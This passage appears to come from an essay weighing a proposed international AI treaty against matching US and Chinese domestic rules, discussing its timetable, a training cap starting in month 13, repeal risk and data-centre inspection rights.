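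The timetable gives this view some support. For the first twelve months, the hypothetical treaty does nothing to limit companies, and most of the useful work is voluntary or political. Governments could do that work through existing bodies without signing anything. Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge the political obstacles but still recommend a treaty, because the risks are severe and no country can contain them within its borders.

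Existing institutions have had several years to limit training and have not done so. The cap in the timetable starts in month 13 because Congress and the Chinese ministries make domestic rules, and the two governments could adopt matching rules without a treaty. This would avoid years of negotiation, but either government could repeal its rules without notice, and neither would have a right to visit the other's data centres.
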